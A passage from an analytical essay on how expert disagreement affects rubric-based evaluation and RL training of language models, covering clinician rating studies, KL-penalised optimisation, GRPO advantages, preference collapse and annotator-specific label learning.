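It is also unclear whether these outlooks belong to schools or only to three individuals. The study has one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it doesn't show that a second safety-first psychiatrist would have scored the responses as A did. The three also have similar professional backgrounds. All of them describe their orientation as biopsychosocial (combining biological, psychological and social causes), use cognitive behavioural therapy and trained at American institutions.

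Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger group. The researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting and found them almost evenly divided on safety, empathy and correctness, so the original three were probably not unusual. But an even division could come from two organised schools of thought, from a hundred personal opinions or from people who weren't sure. To identify schools, researchers would need to show that psychiatrists with the same outlook agree with one another more than with everyone else.

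Jafari and colleagues also found more disagreement where mistakes would be most dangerous. The three ratings of a response lay an average of 0.602 points from their mean for responses about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. For comparison, the average distance is 0.44 points for ratings of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5.

The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is only about a seventh of a point. The pattern is clearer among the ten most disputed responses, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm, although those topics made up just a fifth of the dataset.

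### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

Clinicians sometimes agree more closely on this subject. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested the rubric for VERA-MH, a safety evaluation for chatbots. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three licensed clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Agreement among them (alpha) was 0.77. All three agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings, and they split two to one on 113.

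Agreement was far lower in an earlier version. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians' ratings matched 48% of the time on whether the chatbot detected risk and 36% on whether it took appropriate action. For the later study, the clinicians trained and calibrated together, filled in a form with 30 defined items, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The studies differ in too many ways to show which change helped most, but together they suggest that much of the early disagreement was avoidable.

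The new form's rules also determined some of the ratings. If a user showed signs of risk and the chatbot failed to clarify them, the rating had to be "High Potential for Harm", even if the clinician thought the chatbot had handled the conversation well in other ways, because the worst item sets the score for its dimension. Clinicians who saw no sign of risk had to mark the other four dimensions "Not Relevant", so some agreement was automatic. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH.

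In Bentley's data, the clinicians' disagreements were not a simple conflict between professions. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. If the professions formed rival schools, the two counsellors or therapists would often have outvoted the psychologist. They did so in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 if each rater were equally likely to dissent.

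### Clear criteria and contested standards

Narrower criteria can produce high agreement even without experts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) covers replies to users who have delusions or hallucinations. The researchers consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, tested draft criteria on three sample messages, and rewrote those with low rater agreement. The final list has seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response fails to suggest professional help.

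Two people without clinical training then independently applied the list to 64 responses from four models. Their kappa was 0.80, higher than the agreement between physicians or psychiatrists in the other studies. This shows that the questions are clear enough for lay people to answer consistently, but not whether clinicians would accept those questions as a standard of safe care.

Model graders also did best on the most concrete question. Gemini's answers matched the human consensus perfectly on whether a response failed to recommend professional help. A majority vote of three models reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response embellished a delusion.

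Practice may differ on one of the clear questions. Reese and colleagues count a response as unsafe if it challenges or questions a delusion, because this may lead the user to look for further proof of it. But they cite guidelines under which clinicians should encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and should offer them alternative explanations. The two positions may be compatible, since a therapist who knows a patient can do things that an anonymous chatbot should not. Still, a psychiatrist could reasonably want a chatbot to suggest another explanation gently, and this criterion would penalise that response.

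The psychosis criteria also conflict with the psychiatrists' rubric, though both teams worked with clinicians. Jafari and colleagues award a 4 for active listening if a response asks clarifying questions, and a 4 for practical help if it offers several specific, feasible steps. Reese and colleagues mark a response unsafe if it keeps asking about the content of the user's beliefs or gives any practical advice beyond a referral.

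A user might say that neighbours are sending messages through the walls. A reply that asks what the messages say and suggests ways to sleep better could gain points under one rubric and fail two criteria under the other. Consistent grading would not remove this conflict, as with the two ear-infection rubrics.

### Separating conviction from wavering

A statistical framework by Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, shows what data researchers would need to identify the cause of a disagreement. They treat the label that person *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as the product of several influences:

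$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here *μ* is the interpretation that people share, *δ* is a particular person's stable departure from it on that item, and *β* is the item's difficulty for everyone. The term *ρ* covers a person's general tendencies, such as strictness, and *σ* covers passing influences, such as tiredness. Level noise corresponds to *ρ*, pattern noise to *δ* and occasion noise to *σ*. Legitimate disagreement would appear in *δ*, along with personal quirks.

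Chew and colleagues applied their framework to an ordinary language task. Four people decided whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on clear ones, but this figure is partly an artifact, because the measure of ambiguity came from the same labels. A more informative result is that people were less likely to reject their own earlier answers on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68). People who disagree with one another but stand by their own answers fit the pattern expected from legitimate disagreement, not carelessness.

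The researchers also found that some people were especially likely to accept certain others' answers, which they take as a sign of shared interpretations. The evidence is thin, since four people form only 16 author-reviewer pairs, and four of those are people reviewing their own work. Chew and colleagues themselves warn that such patterns don't prove that several answers are valid. Two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, and experts may disagree with novices because they know more.

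Neither medical study collected the data that the framework requires. The three psychiatrists all rated the same responses, which makes their general strictness easy to measure, but they rated each response only once. In HealthBench, most cases also had only two graders. Repeated grading would distinguish the two imaginary professions described earlier, because physicians from rival schools would give the same marks again, while the coin-tossers would reverse about half of their marks on contested cases.

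Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might account for 20–40% of their residual, based on how often pathologists change their own diagnosis of atypia. This estimate is a guess, because reading a difficult slide is a different task from checking a chatbot's reply against a criterion.

### Predicting which items experts will contest

If developers could tell in advance which items would divide experts, they could send those items to more reviewers and use ordinary answer keys for the rest. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict such disagreement from five simple features, including response length and how much a criterion relied on value judgments.

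The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a prediction method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen split case than to a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The simple features scored 0.58. Methods based on embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, did no better than guessing.

In 2019, Raghu and colleagues had reached an AUC of 0.78 when predicting which cases would divide experts grading diabetic eye disease. Suppose a developer flags the fifth of cases with the highest prediction scores, experts split on 22.5% of all cases, and the scores for split and unsplit cases follow bell curves of equal width. About 53% of the flagged cases would be real splits with an AUC of 0.78, compared with about 30% with an AUC of 0.58.

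A blurred or borderline photograph may look hard to judge. In HealthBench, the difficulty often seems to lie in how a particular response fits a criterion, even though the response and the criterion may each look clear on their own.

Having only two graders per case also limits how well anyone can predict disagreement. When a case divides the profession evenly, two graders will still agree half the time, and the data will then record the case as uncontested. In the imaginary profession with two schools, even someone who knew which cases were contested would get an AUC of only about 0.85. An AUC of 0.58 is still weak, but more graders per case would give a fairer test.

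Asking physicians about the prompt may predict disagreement at least as well as the automatic features do. Among the 8,526 cases with uncertainty labels, the reducible-uncertainty label alone would give an AUC of about 0.61. Topic predicts disagreement poorly, since the rate varied only from 19% to 30% across the seven groups of HealthBench criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that a response's average pass rate predicts disagreement fairly well (AUC 0.69), but they calculated it from the physicians' own marks, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which cases need extra graders.

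Predictions may also go out of date during training. Jafari and colleagues found that disagreement depended on which model had written the response. On the boundaries scale, the psychiatrists' ratings of GPT-5's responses differed from their average by 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4, the next highest. A policy's style changes as it learns, so experts who apply a criterion consistently to its early responses may disagree when they apply it to later ones.

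## What optimisation does with a contested key

If 60% of experts prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, a model trained to maximise reward based on their judgments will usually give the first answer far more than 60% of the time, even when every mark is accurate and training works perfectly.

Suppose experts split 60 to 40 between two defensible answers to a question, A and B. In the ear-infection case, A could be an antibiotic today and B a plan to wait. Suppose also that the model gives each answer half the time before training.

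### The best policy under a KL penalty

A model trained only to raise its reward may lose fluency or exploit flaws in the scoring. Developers therefore often subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model. This cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more likely the trained model's responses have become, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over everything it writes. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

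$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where *R(y)* is the reward for response *y*, *π(y)* is its probability under the trained policy and *π*₀*(y)* is its probability under the starting model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term *λ* for that constraint and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

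$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for *π(y)* gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Dividing the result for A by the result for B removes the unknown constant:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,\exp\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and the exponential magnifies it. With β = 0.05, a difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7, and a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 485 million.

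A real model can word each answer in many ways, but grouping the wordings into A and B doesn't change the result if the reward depends only on which answer a response gives. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how trained models lose alternative strategies, uses a similar step to derive an equality between the KL divergence of distributions over full responses and that of distributions over the strategies behind them.

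### Four ways to score the same question

The table applies the formula with β = 0.05 to two starting models, one that gives each answer half the time and one that gives B 80% of the time.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Share of B after training, from 50% | Share of B after training, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 121 million |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
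| 0.52 | 0.50 | 40% | 73% |

The first row shows an answer key that accepts only A. Training with this key almost eliminates B from the model's answers, even though four in ten experts would have chosen B.

In the second row, the developer asks a whole panel and rewards each answer by its share of the votes. This is fairer to B's supporters, but A still earns more on every attempt, so the even-handed starting model still ends up giving A about 98% of the time. Ignoring the penalty, a model that gives A with probability *p* earns an average reward of 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which rises until *p* is 1. A model that copied the experts' split would match a randomly chosen expert only 52% of the time, whereas one that always answered A would match 60% of the time.

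Accepting both answers, as in the third row, removes the pressure toward A. The model keeps its original split between A and B, which came from earlier training and may not match the experts' split. A model that began by recommending B 80% of the time would continue to do so.

The last row comes close to reproducing the experts' split from an even start. The exact difference in reward is 0.05 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.0203, a tenth of the difference between the vote shares. For other cases, if *q(y)* is the share of experts who prefer answer *y*, the reward must be

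$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + c$$

where *c* is any constant. The starting model that favours B would need a difference of about 0.09 in favour of A. A developer would therefore have to estimate both the experts' split and the model's starting split for every question, and recalculate the rewards whenever β changed.

Raising β is simpler but has a serious drawback. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and an even start, a β of about 0.49 would also produce a 60/40 split. But the same β normally applies to every training question. On a question with one right and one wrong answer, scored 1 and 0, a model that started at 50/50 would still give the wrong answer 12% of the time. Developers often choose much lower values. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image models with rubrics, uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them. At 0.02, a model trained on the averaged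 votes would give B in about one response in 22,000.

It isn't obvious that a model should copy the experts' split. If it recommended an antibiotic to six families and waiting to four, purely by chance, it would treat them as arbitrarily as defendants assigned to different judges. A response that explains both options would avoid this, but if the key gives full marks only for firmly recommending one option, training will suppress the balanced answer along with recommendations of the other.

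### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In its simplest example, 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. If training doesn't penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the best policy always gives the first response.

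A reward model of this kind can make the A/B result more extreme than averaging the votes does. Under the usual statistical model of comparisons, a 60/40 preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, instead of the 0.2 that averaging gives. If the odds start even and β = 0.05, training moves them to about 3,300 to 1. Xiao and colleagues show that the penalised policy matches the reward model's preferences when β is 1 and the starting model gives every valid response the same probability. Real language models don't start that way. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, the starting model often gave one nearly all the probability, perhaps because longer responses have much lower probabilities.

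Preference collapse can therefore come from a lopsided starting model as well as from a small β. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety and makes the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences. On a small model, the first version produced largely meaningless text, because removing the penalty also removed the starting model's information about what ordinary language looks like. A second version applied the new term only to responses that the starting model considered reasonably likely. It brought the trained models closer to the reward model's preferences but did not match them fully.

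The KL penalty can leave a response possible but so unlikely that no user would ever see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal policy gives some probability to every response the starting model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability of 1 in 485 million also satisfies it.

The 2026 papers mostly attribute the problem to the objective itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) finds that under common settings, such as weak penalties, the distribution that training aims for is already concentrated, so better optimisation would only bring the model closer to it. The paper reaches the same conclusion for the forward KL penalty, which averages over the starting model's responses instead of the trained model's. In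 the A/B example with an even start, a forward penalty with β = 0.05 would leave B with 2.4% under the key that accepts only A, and 11% under the averaged votes. Both shares are much higher than under the usual penalty, but still far below 40%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability the model currently gives that outcome, which increases the reward for rare answers. The model should then give answers in proportion to their original rewards, so votes of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce a 60/40 split. To apply this to free text, a developer would first need a reliable way to tell which answer each response gives.

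Even if an answer key accepts both answers, training may not keep both in use. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are 1 for any valid response and 0 for the rest. In theory, a weak penalty for departing from the original model should remove the invalid responses and leave the valid ones in their original proportions. But a real model may be unable to remove all its errors, and training then favours a policy with slightly fewer errors even if it is much less varied. Suppose that a model makes a disqualifying error in 1% of its A responses and 5% of its B responses, and can't learn to avoid either. The average rewards are 0.99 and 0.95, so with a penalty weight of β = 0.05 and equal starting shares, A's share rises to 69%. With β = 0.01 it reaches 98%, and the model rarely gives B even though the experts accepted both answers.

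### Standardised rewards

The formula describes where training should end if it maximises the stated rewards. GRPO, the usual algorithm for training on rubrics, first rescales those rewards within each group of responses to a prompt. It gives response *i* an advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update favours or discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation. For a group with five A responses and three B responses, the results are:

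| Rewards for A and B | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.625 | 0.484 | 0.775 | −1.291 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.097 | 0.775 | −1.291 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5025 | 0.0097 | 0.775 | −1.291 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows have identical advantages because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference in reward and leaves only its direction. Even if the developer paid for a panel and recorded its votes, the update from this group is the same as if one supporter of A had written the key.

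In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with groups of eight, using a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. That formula would change the advantages to 0.725 and −1.208, but they would still be the same for all three sets of rewards. Their published training objective limits how strongly each update can respond to an advantage but has no KL penalty, so nothing in it stops the model from moving entirely to A.

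With a KL penalty, standardising also changes where training ends. In a group with only two reward levels, the advantages of A and B differ by at least 2, whereas the averaged votes differ by 0.2. Standardising therefore makes the difference at least ten times as large while β stays the same, and B would fall well below 1.8%. It would also enlarge the difference of 0.02 chosen to reproduce the experts' split, so training would no longer produce that split.

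The equivalence fails if the group contains a third score level. Suppose one of the three B responses contains a dangerous error and earns 0 under any scoring. With a key that accepts only A, the other two B responses still have advantages of −1.291, the same as the dangerous one. With the averaged votes, the advantages are 0.630 for A, −0.378 for B and −2.394 for the dangerous response. The panel's votes now change the update, which mostly discourages the error. This protection for B weakens as the model stops making such errors and the groups return to two levels.

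It also no longer holds if the developer subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages are then 0.375 and −0.625 for the key that accepts only A, but 0.075 and −0.125 for the averaged votes. Updates from the averaged votes still favour A, but are a fifth as strong, so a KL penalty can stop them at the 98% that the formula predicts.

Accepting both answers gives every response in the group an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues treat such ties as lost information. When all eight rewards are equal, their system pairs up the responses and has a judge model compare each pair in both orders. A response that wins in both orders receives an advantage of 1, and the loser receives −1. This makes sense when one response is better. But if the responses tied because the key accepts two schools of thought, and the judge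 consistently prefers one school, the tiebreak would train the model to favour that school.

### Averaging over groups of people

Ordinary preference data has a related problem. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like pure annotation errors. After developers merged the votes into one label, training rewarded models equally for decisive choices whether or not the annotators had agreed. GRPO can have the same effect even when developers keep the vote shares.

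Xiao and colleagues cite a proof by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) that a single reward can't represent several groups without error if their preferences differ enough. This problem is separate from preference collapse, which occurs even if the reward model is perfect. Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-served group instead of the average. In the A/B example, suppose each group scores its preferred answer 1 and the other 0. If the model gives A with probability *p*, supporters of A and B receive average rewards of *p* and 1 − *p*, and the smaller of these is largest when *p* is one half. This protects B, but the result would be 50/50 even if only 5% of experts supported B. The method therefore depends heavily on a prior decision about which groups count as legitimate schools, a question that the courts in Pennsylvania and England answered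 differently.

### One disputed step in a long rubric

Most of a rubric may be uncontroversial, so a disputed criterion might seem to do little harm. Suppose a rubric has 20 points of criteria that both schools accept and 8 points for a step that only school A recommends. Another version also takes away 8 points for recommending school B's step. Both divide the points earned by the 28 positive points available:

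| Response | B's step earns nothing | B's step loses 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| All shared criteria, plus A's step | 28/28 = 1.00 | 28/28 = 1.00 |
| All shared criteria, plus B's step | 20/28 = 0.71 | 12/28 = 0.43 |
| All shared criteria, neither step | 20/28 = 0.71 | 20/28 = 0.71 |
| 12 of the 20 shared points, plus A's step | 20/28 = 0.71 | 20/28 = 0.71 |

Under the first rubric, a flawless school B response scores no better than a school A response that misses 8 of the shared points, which might include the warning signs or the right dose. Under the second, the same school B response ties with a school A response that earns only 4 of the 20 shared points.

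Suppose the model already meets all the shared criteria and chooses only between the two schools' steps. If it initially splits its responses evenly between them and β = 0.05, the KL formula gives school B's share after training as about one in 300 responses under the first rubric and one in 92,000 under the second. The 20 shared points don't change these results, because they raise both scores equally and cancel out.

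A judge can penalise a response for following one school even if the rubric has no criterion against that school's approach. Zhu and colleagues' judge marks each criterion as correct, missing or wrong, and scores wrong as −1. It is instructed to count contradictions and substitutions as wrong. If the judge classes school B's step as a substitute for school A's, a response from school B loses credit.

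Rubric scores usually have many levels, so GRPO's advantages do depend on how large the disputed difference is compared with other differences in the group. As the model improves on the criteria the experts agree on, training can concentrate more on the disputed step. Suppose half of the responses follow each school and the first rubric applies. Early on, scores on the agreed criteria have a standard deviation of 5 points. The disputed step adds a standard deviation of 4, so if the two are independent it accounts for 39% of the variance in rewards. Later, when the model meets nearly all the agreed criteria and their standard deviation has fallen to 1, the disputed step accounts for 94%.

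### What a match with the key can show

Developers normally track training by measuring how often the model matches the answer key. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) advise against calling such a figure "accuracy" unless the key meets the profession's standard for establishing the truth, because otherwise the figure measures only agreement with a comparison method.

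According to Borgohain and Mariathas, Chen and colleagues show that when labels are 70% reproducible, a model's measured concordance with them can range from 40% to 100%. A simple example gives the same range. Suppose two experts each write a key for 100 cases and differ on 30, and a model matches the first key on 70. If the 30 cases it misses are the ones the experts differ on, and it gives the second expert's answers there, it matches the second key on all 100. If it misses 30 other cases, it matches the second key on only 40, because it differs from that key on those 30 and on the 30 where the experts differ.

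Between these extremes, the model would match the second key on about 58 cases if the questions have two possible answers and its mismatches are unrelated to the second expert's. The range narrows as the model gets closer to the first key. A model that matches the first key on 90% of cases would match the second on 60% to 80%, and one that matches the first key perfectly must match the second on exactly 70%. With less reproducible labels, the range may include almost every possible result. The obstetricians matched their colleagues' decisions only 48% of the time, and a model that matched one key at that rate could match another on anywhere from none to all of the cases.

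Borgohain and Mariathas apply similar reasoning to HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 as a grader scores 0.709 for agreement with physicians (macro F1, on which 1 is perfect). Physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. The grader's shortfall is therefore probably due more to the physicians' disagreement than to any weakness in the model.

By the same arithmetic, a rising reward during training can hide falling agreement with the second expert. Suppose the model starts with all of the second expert's answers, so it matches the second key on 100 cases and the first on 70. Training it to match the first key perfectly raises its measured score from 70% to 100% and lowers its match with the second key from 100% to 70%.

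## Models trained on one expert's judgments

In theory, a model trained on one school's answer key should almost never give the other school's answer. Nobody seems to have tested this by training language models on rubrics from rival experts. The nearest evidence comes mostly from older experiments, in which researchers trained simpler models on one person's labels and checked whether the models picked up that person's habits.

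### Eleven consultants, eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used 60 hourly records of intensive-care patients in Glasgow. Each record gave six measurements, such as heart rate and the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that supports blood pressure. Eleven consultants independently rated how ill each patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The researchers trained eleven classifiers, models that sort cases into fixed categories, each on one consultant's ratings.

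The researchers ran all 11 classifiers on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. The average kappa between pairs was 0.255, and the least similar pair agreed no more than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.236. For the Glasgow records, the paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. It links this figure to "internal validation", so the figure may measure agreement among the classifiers rather than the consultants. But the researchers also report that the consultants' own ratings differed about as much as the classifiers' ratings did in Bern.

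Low agreement alone doesn't prove that each classifier had absorbed its consultant's view. Sixty records are very few, and two classifiers trained on separate batches of one consultant's ratings might also disagree. The study has no such comparison. Two consultants whose ratings were easy for a classifier to reproduce provide better evidence:

| Share of patients rated | Consultant 2, Glasgow | Classifier 2, Bern | Consultant 8, Glasgow | Classifier 8, Bern |
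|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (middle category) | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36.7% | 12.5% |
| E (most ill) | 10.0% | 11.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Consultant 8 put 22 of the 60 patients in the middle category and consultant 2 put only two there. Their classifiers differed in the same direction on patients neither consultant had seen. The two consultants mainly differed in how they used the scale, but some classifiers also relied on different measurements. For ratings of A, consultant 4's classifier depended most on noradrenaline and consultant 2's on the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing. That may reflect different ideas of what makes a patient stable.

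The researchers also tried combining the consultants' judgments. Half of the patients in the Bern records left intensive care alive within the next hour and half died, so the researchers counted A as correct for the first group and E for the second. A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254, which here means it was right for 25.4% of patients. Another was trained on the majority vote of only those consultants whose ratings were easiest to reproduce. It was right for 43.8%, better than nearly all the classifiers trained on a single consultant's judgments.

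Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that developers should check how learnable each expert's labels are before seeking a consensus. These scores only weakly support that advice, because answering A for every patient would have been right 50% of the time. The consultants had rated how ill patients were, not whether they would die within the hour, and a classifier got no credit for answering B or D. Following the advice could also exclude a good expert. The researchers acknowledge that ratings may be hard to reproduce because they are inconsistent or because they follow a more complex rule, and that 60 records may be too few to learn such a rule.

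### Recognising the author

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether a language model picks up the habits of the people who wrote its training examples. The study used BERT, a small model by today's standards, and three datasets written by paid online workers.

When the researchers told the model who had written each question, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It rose by less than two points on each of the other two datasets. The model could also recognise many writers from their text alone. Its F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed and false identifications, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA.

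The researchers then removed five writers' questions from the OpenBookQA training data and tested the model on those questions. They did this with five different groups of writers, and each time accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size.

To test whether some writers simply asked harder questions, the researchers held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10–30% of that writer's questions back into training while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so those questions had not been especially hard. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which has more than 400,000 examples.

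BERT had probably learned writing habits, such as phrases that one worker tended to put in correct answers. This is different from learning a professional opinion, but it matters for rubrics because the same expert often writes both a question and its rubric, as in *PRBench*. A policy could learn to recognise an author's questions by their style and give the kind of answer that author rewards. A test by the same authors would then overstate how much the policy had improved. Geva and colleagues recommend taking training and test examples from different people. The risk is probably lower when each person writes only a few tasks. *PRBench* averages about six tasks per professional, whereas one worker wrote 24% of the OpenBookQA questions.

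### What majority votes remove

In *How Many Annotators Do We Need?* (2020), Wilm, Bertram and colleagues had 12 veterinary pathologists mark the dividing cells, called mitotic figures, in images of 50 dog tumours. The number of these cells helps predict how a tumour will progress. One pathologist marked 1,324 and another marked 4,412.

The researchers trained detection models on one pathologist's labels or on a majority vote among several. They graded every model against the cells that at least seven of the 12 pathologists had marked:

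| Pathologists who labelled the training images | Lowest F1 | Median F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.726 | 0.763 |
| 3, chosen at random | 0.728 | 0.750 | 0.769 |
| 11, chosen at random | 0.746 | 0.763 | 0.769 |

A developer who relied on one pathologist's judgments could get a good model or a poor one. Using three pathologists removed most of that risk, and adding eight more reduced it only a little further.

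Voting works well here because a cell either is dividing or isn't. Many of the disagreements probably come from cells that someone overlooked or misread, and a vote cancels errors that people make independently. For example, models trained on the majority vote of the three pathologists who agreed least with the whole group had a median F1 of 0.756, slightly above the 0.751 for the three who agreed most. If the three who agreed least had shared an unusual standard, their vote would have preserved it. With groups of five, however, models trained on the vote of those who agreed most did better (0.759 against 0.740).

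The study doesn't report how well each model matched the labels of the pathologist who trained it, so it can't show whether a low-scoring model had copied that pathologist's habits or had learned poorly.

*A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy* compares how well a model for reading eye scans agreed with two groups of graders, only one of which had labelled its training data. It finds no sign that the model copied that group's standard. The model's kappa was 0.57 with one group and 0.56 with the other. The two groups agreed with each other fairly well (0.65), so neither had a very distinctive standard to copy. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to allow for a moderate difference in the model's agreement with the two groups.

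### Too few correct answers

A narrow key can also teach a model to avoid a question. *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) examines programs that correct language learners' grammar, which developers usually score by comparing their output with one or two reference answers. In the sentence "This is especially to people who are overseas", one annotator replaced "to" with "true for" and another replaced it with "relevant to". A program that wrote "important for" would match neither answer.

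Researchers collected corrections of 52 short sentences from online workers and estimated that each sentence has more than 1,300 different corrections on average. Most of these corrections are rare, but reviewers judged even the rarest ones to be valid 78% of the time. Even with 20 randomly chosen reference corrections per sentence, a perfect program would match one of them only about half the time.

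Leaving a phrase alone can therefore earn more than correcting it. Choshen and Abend show that this happens when

$$p_{\text{correct}} \times p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}$$

Here *p*<sub>detect</sub> is the probability that the phrase is wrong, *p*<sub>correct</sub> the probability that the program finds a valid correction, and *p*<sub>coverage</sub> the probability that the references include that correction. Suppose these are 80%, 70% and 25%. Correcting the phrase then earns credit 17.5% of the time, and leaving it alone 20% of the time. If the references covered half of the valid corrections, correcting would earn credit 35% of the time and would be the better choice.

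Existing programs corrected much less than people. The human references changed six words in each of 36 sentences, while no program changed six words in more than five sentences. No dataset with several references per sentence was large enough to retrain a program, so the researchers took 100 candidate corrections per sentence from an existing program and picked the highest-scoring one. With more references, the winning candidates changed more words. This fits the idea that training on narrow keys made programs correct too little, but doesn't prove it.

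The first ear-infection rubric creates the same incentive, because a response that doesn't mention antibiotics scores higher than one that advises waiting. A model trained on rubrics like this might learn to say nothing about the contested choice instead of adopting the rubric author's view.

### Language models trained on different people's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained newer language models on judgments from different groups of the public rather than experts. They collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, then trained versions of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair.

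The source of the ratings had a small effect on the models' responses, which a separate language model scored. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by a similar amount, and training on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic responses than training on men's.

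Raters within each group agreed poorly, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44, so the groups are not schools of thought. The groups didn't grade the finished models, so the study doesn't show that liberals would prefer the model trained on liberals' ratings. Conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, so some of the difference may come from leniency rather than different ideas of what emotional awareness is.

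Most of this training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. The size of a group effect under one method may therefore be a poor predictor of its size under another.

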